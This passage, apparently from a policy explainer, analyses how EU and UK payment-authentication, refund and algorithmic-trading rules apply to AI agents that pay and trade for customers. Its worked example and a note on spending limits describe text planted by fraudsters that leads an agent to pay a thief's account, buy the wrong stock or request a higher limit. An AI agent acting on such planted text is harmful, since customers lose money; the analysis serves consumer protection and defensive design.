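| Own accounts | Both accounts belong to the customer and are at the same bank | Moving savings into an account the agent can spend from |
| Low risk | At most €100, €250 or €500, depending on the bank's fraud rate | One payment to a stranger |

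For small payments, the bank can count either the total since the last strong authentication, which may not exceed €100, or the number of payments, which may not exceed five. Neither count includes the new payment. Read literally, this lets an agent make four payments of €30 under the first limit, because the total before the fourth is only €90, and six under the second, for a total of €180.

The trusted-payee exemption has no maximum amount. It is a good defence against thieves but does nothing about an agent that misreads a figure.

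To use the low-risk exemption for bank transfers of up to €500, a bank must keep fraud at or below 0.005% of the value of the transfers it sends. For transfers of up to €100, the limit is 0.015%. The bank must also check each payment for warning signs, including spending that is abnormal for the customer. These checks could catch an agent's first strange purchase, but if the agent shops at 3 a.m. every night, the bank's software may come to treat that as normal.

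The regulation also limits a licensed account information service to reading the accounts that the customer has designated. When the customer isn't actively asking for data, the service may check no more than four times a day unless the bank agrees to more. Robinhood, by contrast, lets an outside agent read all of the customer's accounts.

### Proof and refunds under the second Payment Services Directive

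The law firm Ashurst notes that a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 of PSD2 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. A record that somebody used the customer's card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented.

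The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer must report the payment promptly and within 13 months. After a theft, the customer may have to bear up to €50 (£35 in Britain) of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. But if the bank chose not to require strong authentication, including by using an exemption, the customer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

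When a payment goes through a licensed payment initiation service, the customer's bank still pays the refund first, then claims the money from the service if the service was at fault. This would suit payments made by agents, because the customer wouldn't have to work out which company made the mistake. Ashurst asks whether a company whose agent starts bank transfers needs this licence. If it does, PSD2 also forbids the company to change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment.

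These rules help less when the customer has given an agent a broad standing instruction. Suppose a customer authorises an agent to pay "any invoice that matches an order", and it pays a convincing fake for €500. The bank can argue that the customer consented to whatever the agent paid, while the customer can argue that the consent covered only real invoices. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes this as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome. The bank has the burden of proof, but that doesn't settle what the customer consented to.

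A bank that pays the account number it received is generally not liable if the number was wrong, although it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check that the payee's name matches the account before they send a euro transfer. This check should catch many of an agent's errors, provided the warning reaches the customer and not just the agent.

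Britain gives more protection to people whom fraudsters trick into approving a transfer. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse these victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator report 126,000 claims between then and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier. The scheme is designed for cases in which a fraudster deceives a person, so it is unclear whether it covers a customer whose agent made a transfer because of text a fraudster had planted.

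### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from around the end of 2028.

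The most useful change for people with agents will let customers set a maximum per payment or per period for each payment method. If a customer raises a limit by app or phone, the higher limit takes effect after four hours by default. The customer can shorten or remove this delay, but that change is also delayed. An attacker who used planted text to make an agent request a higher limit would therefore not get the extra money at once. The limits would work best if the agent had its own virtual card, since a limit on a shared card would also restrict the customer.

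Banks will have to provide a dashboard that lists the customer's ongoing consents for account information and recurring payments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the dashboard to show who has access, to which account, for what purpose and for how long. Customers will be able to withdraw a consent there at any time.

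A bank generally may not restrict a licensed payment initiation service to payees on the customer's approved list. Lawmakers wanted to stop banks from obstructing competitors, but the rule works against least privilege, because a list of approved payees is one of the best ways to limit an agent. The regulation would be better if it let customers choose this restriction.

Banks will also have to refund consumers when a fraudster manipulates them by posing as their bank. The Portugal Brief points out that this duty doesn't cover a fraudster who poses as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser. The duty also may not cover a fake bank message that fools only the agent.

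New technical standards will replace the 2018 regulation and revise its exemptions, according to A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR*. The drafters could specify how approval should work when an agent chooses the shop.

### Controls on algorithmic trading

An order to buy shares does not need a code tied to the share, the amount or the price. Brokerage accounts also often fall outside payment law. The Council's text defines a payment account as one that can send money to third parties and receive money from them, but many brokerage accounts can only exchange money with the customer's own bank account.

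EU securities law instead requires controls from firms that trade by algorithm. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), requires these firms to have:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range
- a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order
- a limit on the number of messages, such as new orders and cancellations, that the firm sends to an exchange
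- a limit on how often a strategy can repeat, after which the system shuts off until a designated member of staff restarts it
- a "kill" function that can cancel all unfilled orders at once

The limit on repeats is the most relevant to agents because it covers an agent that buys again on every pass of its loop. However, the firm chooses the thresholds, and as with American brokers' limits, they may be far too high to catch one customer's unwanted order.

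A block also has to be hard to override. Linklaters, a law firm, notes that guidance from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, covers both hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The guidance followed a 2022 crash in Nordic share prices. A Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. He dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings without having to read them all. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the rest. A model that enters 100 shares instead of $100 makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

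### Whether a retail customer's agent is covered

A retail customer's agent almost certainly does what MiFID II calls algorithmic trading. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains that the definition covers any trading in which an algorithm determines more than where to send the order or how to process it afterwards. An agent that picks the share, the time and the quantity easily meets this definition. But the duties apply to investment firms, and a person who trades their own savings through an ordinary broker isn't one.

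The broker's position is less clear. If it only passes on orders from the customer's software, it can argue that it isn't trading by algorithm itself. But many brokers use their own software to split or time orders, which would bring those orders under the controls. A broker that gives a client direct electronic access to an exchange must apply controls to the client's orders, but ordinary online brokerage usually doesn't count as direct access.

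The argument would be weak for a broker that hosted an agent in its own app, as Robinhood does in the United States, because the broker's own system would then determine what to buy and when. The broker would have to test the agent, but Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* says such tests are meant to avoid disorderly markets and abusive practices. They might not show whether the agent follows a customer's instructions. The broker might also be giving investment advice or managing the customer's portfolio, and would then have to check that the trades suited the customer.

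### What regulators have said about agents

British regulators have said more about AI agents that make payments than about those that trade. In December 2025 the FCA warned that banks' race to adopt agentic AI carried new risks for retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters they were working with the FCA to prepare customer trials.

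The regulators initially held that their existing rules were broad enough for AI. On 25 March 2026, however, the FCA said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", as Payment Expert (2026) reported. Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, has recommended that it adopt an "agentic supervisory model", according to Pinsent Masons.

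The British government then asked about authentication and liability for agents' payments in a consultation that ran from 14 July to 6 October 2026. Buckingham Capital Consulting reports that the government also proposed moving detailed technical requirements from legislation into FCA rules. The FCA could then change the rule on amount and payee more easily. The FCA should keep the rule for payments to strangers, but could let customers approve a capped budget for named shops, much as recurring-payment consents already do. Freshfields (2026) says payment companies must work out whether they can ensure that an agent's payments match the payer's instructions. A budget that the bank enforces would help them do this.

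At EU level, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors on 26 February about algorithmic trading, which also touches on AI. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that it isn't binding. The briefing concerns firms, so it offers little to a customer who connects an outside agent. The EBA doesn't seem to have said publicly how strong authentication applies to AI agents. In March, Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) described the EU's agent payments as pilots, which may explain the EBA's silence.

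### A wrong payment and a wrong trade for €500

Suppose a customer in the EU tells an agent to pay a €500 deposit to a landlord and buy €500 of shares in a large company. Planted text gives the agent a thief's account number instead of the landlord's, and the name of a thinly traded stock instead of the large company's. The agent buys 100 shares at €5 each, and the price then falls to €1.

The result of the payment depends on what the customer approved:

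- If the customer approved €500 for the landlord and the agent changed the payee afterwards, the code is invalid. The bank refuses the payment and the customer loses nothing.
- If the bank skipped strong authentication because the payment looked low-risk, the customer has a good claim to a full refund by the end of the next business day. The bank might reply that the customer consented by letting the agent choose the account.
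- If the bank showed the thief's name and the customer approved it, the payment was probably authorised and the customer may lose all €500. The name check helps only if the agent submitted the landlord's name with the thief's account number.

For the trade, the broker checks that the token has a trade scope and that the account holds €500. The order is small and priced close to the market, so it passes any price collar or size limit. The customer now has shares worth €100 and has lost €400.

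| | Wrong payment | Wrong trade |
|---|---|---|
| Must the customer approve this amount and target? | Yes, unless an exemption applies | No |
| Who must prove that the customer authorised it? | The bank | Depends on the contract and national law |
| Deadline for refunding an unauthorised transaction | End of the next business day | No equivalent |

The customer could complain to the broker and then to an ombudsman or a court, but would have to show that the broker had breached a duty. This would be difficult if the customer had approved a plain trade scope.

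The customer probably did give one specific approval, for the €500 transfer that funded the brokerage account. They would normally have approved it with a code that named the broker as payee. The agent could then buy and sell with the money any number of times. A broker could require the same kind of code for a detailed grant, such as the earlier XYZ share grant with a maximum price and a cap on total purchases added.
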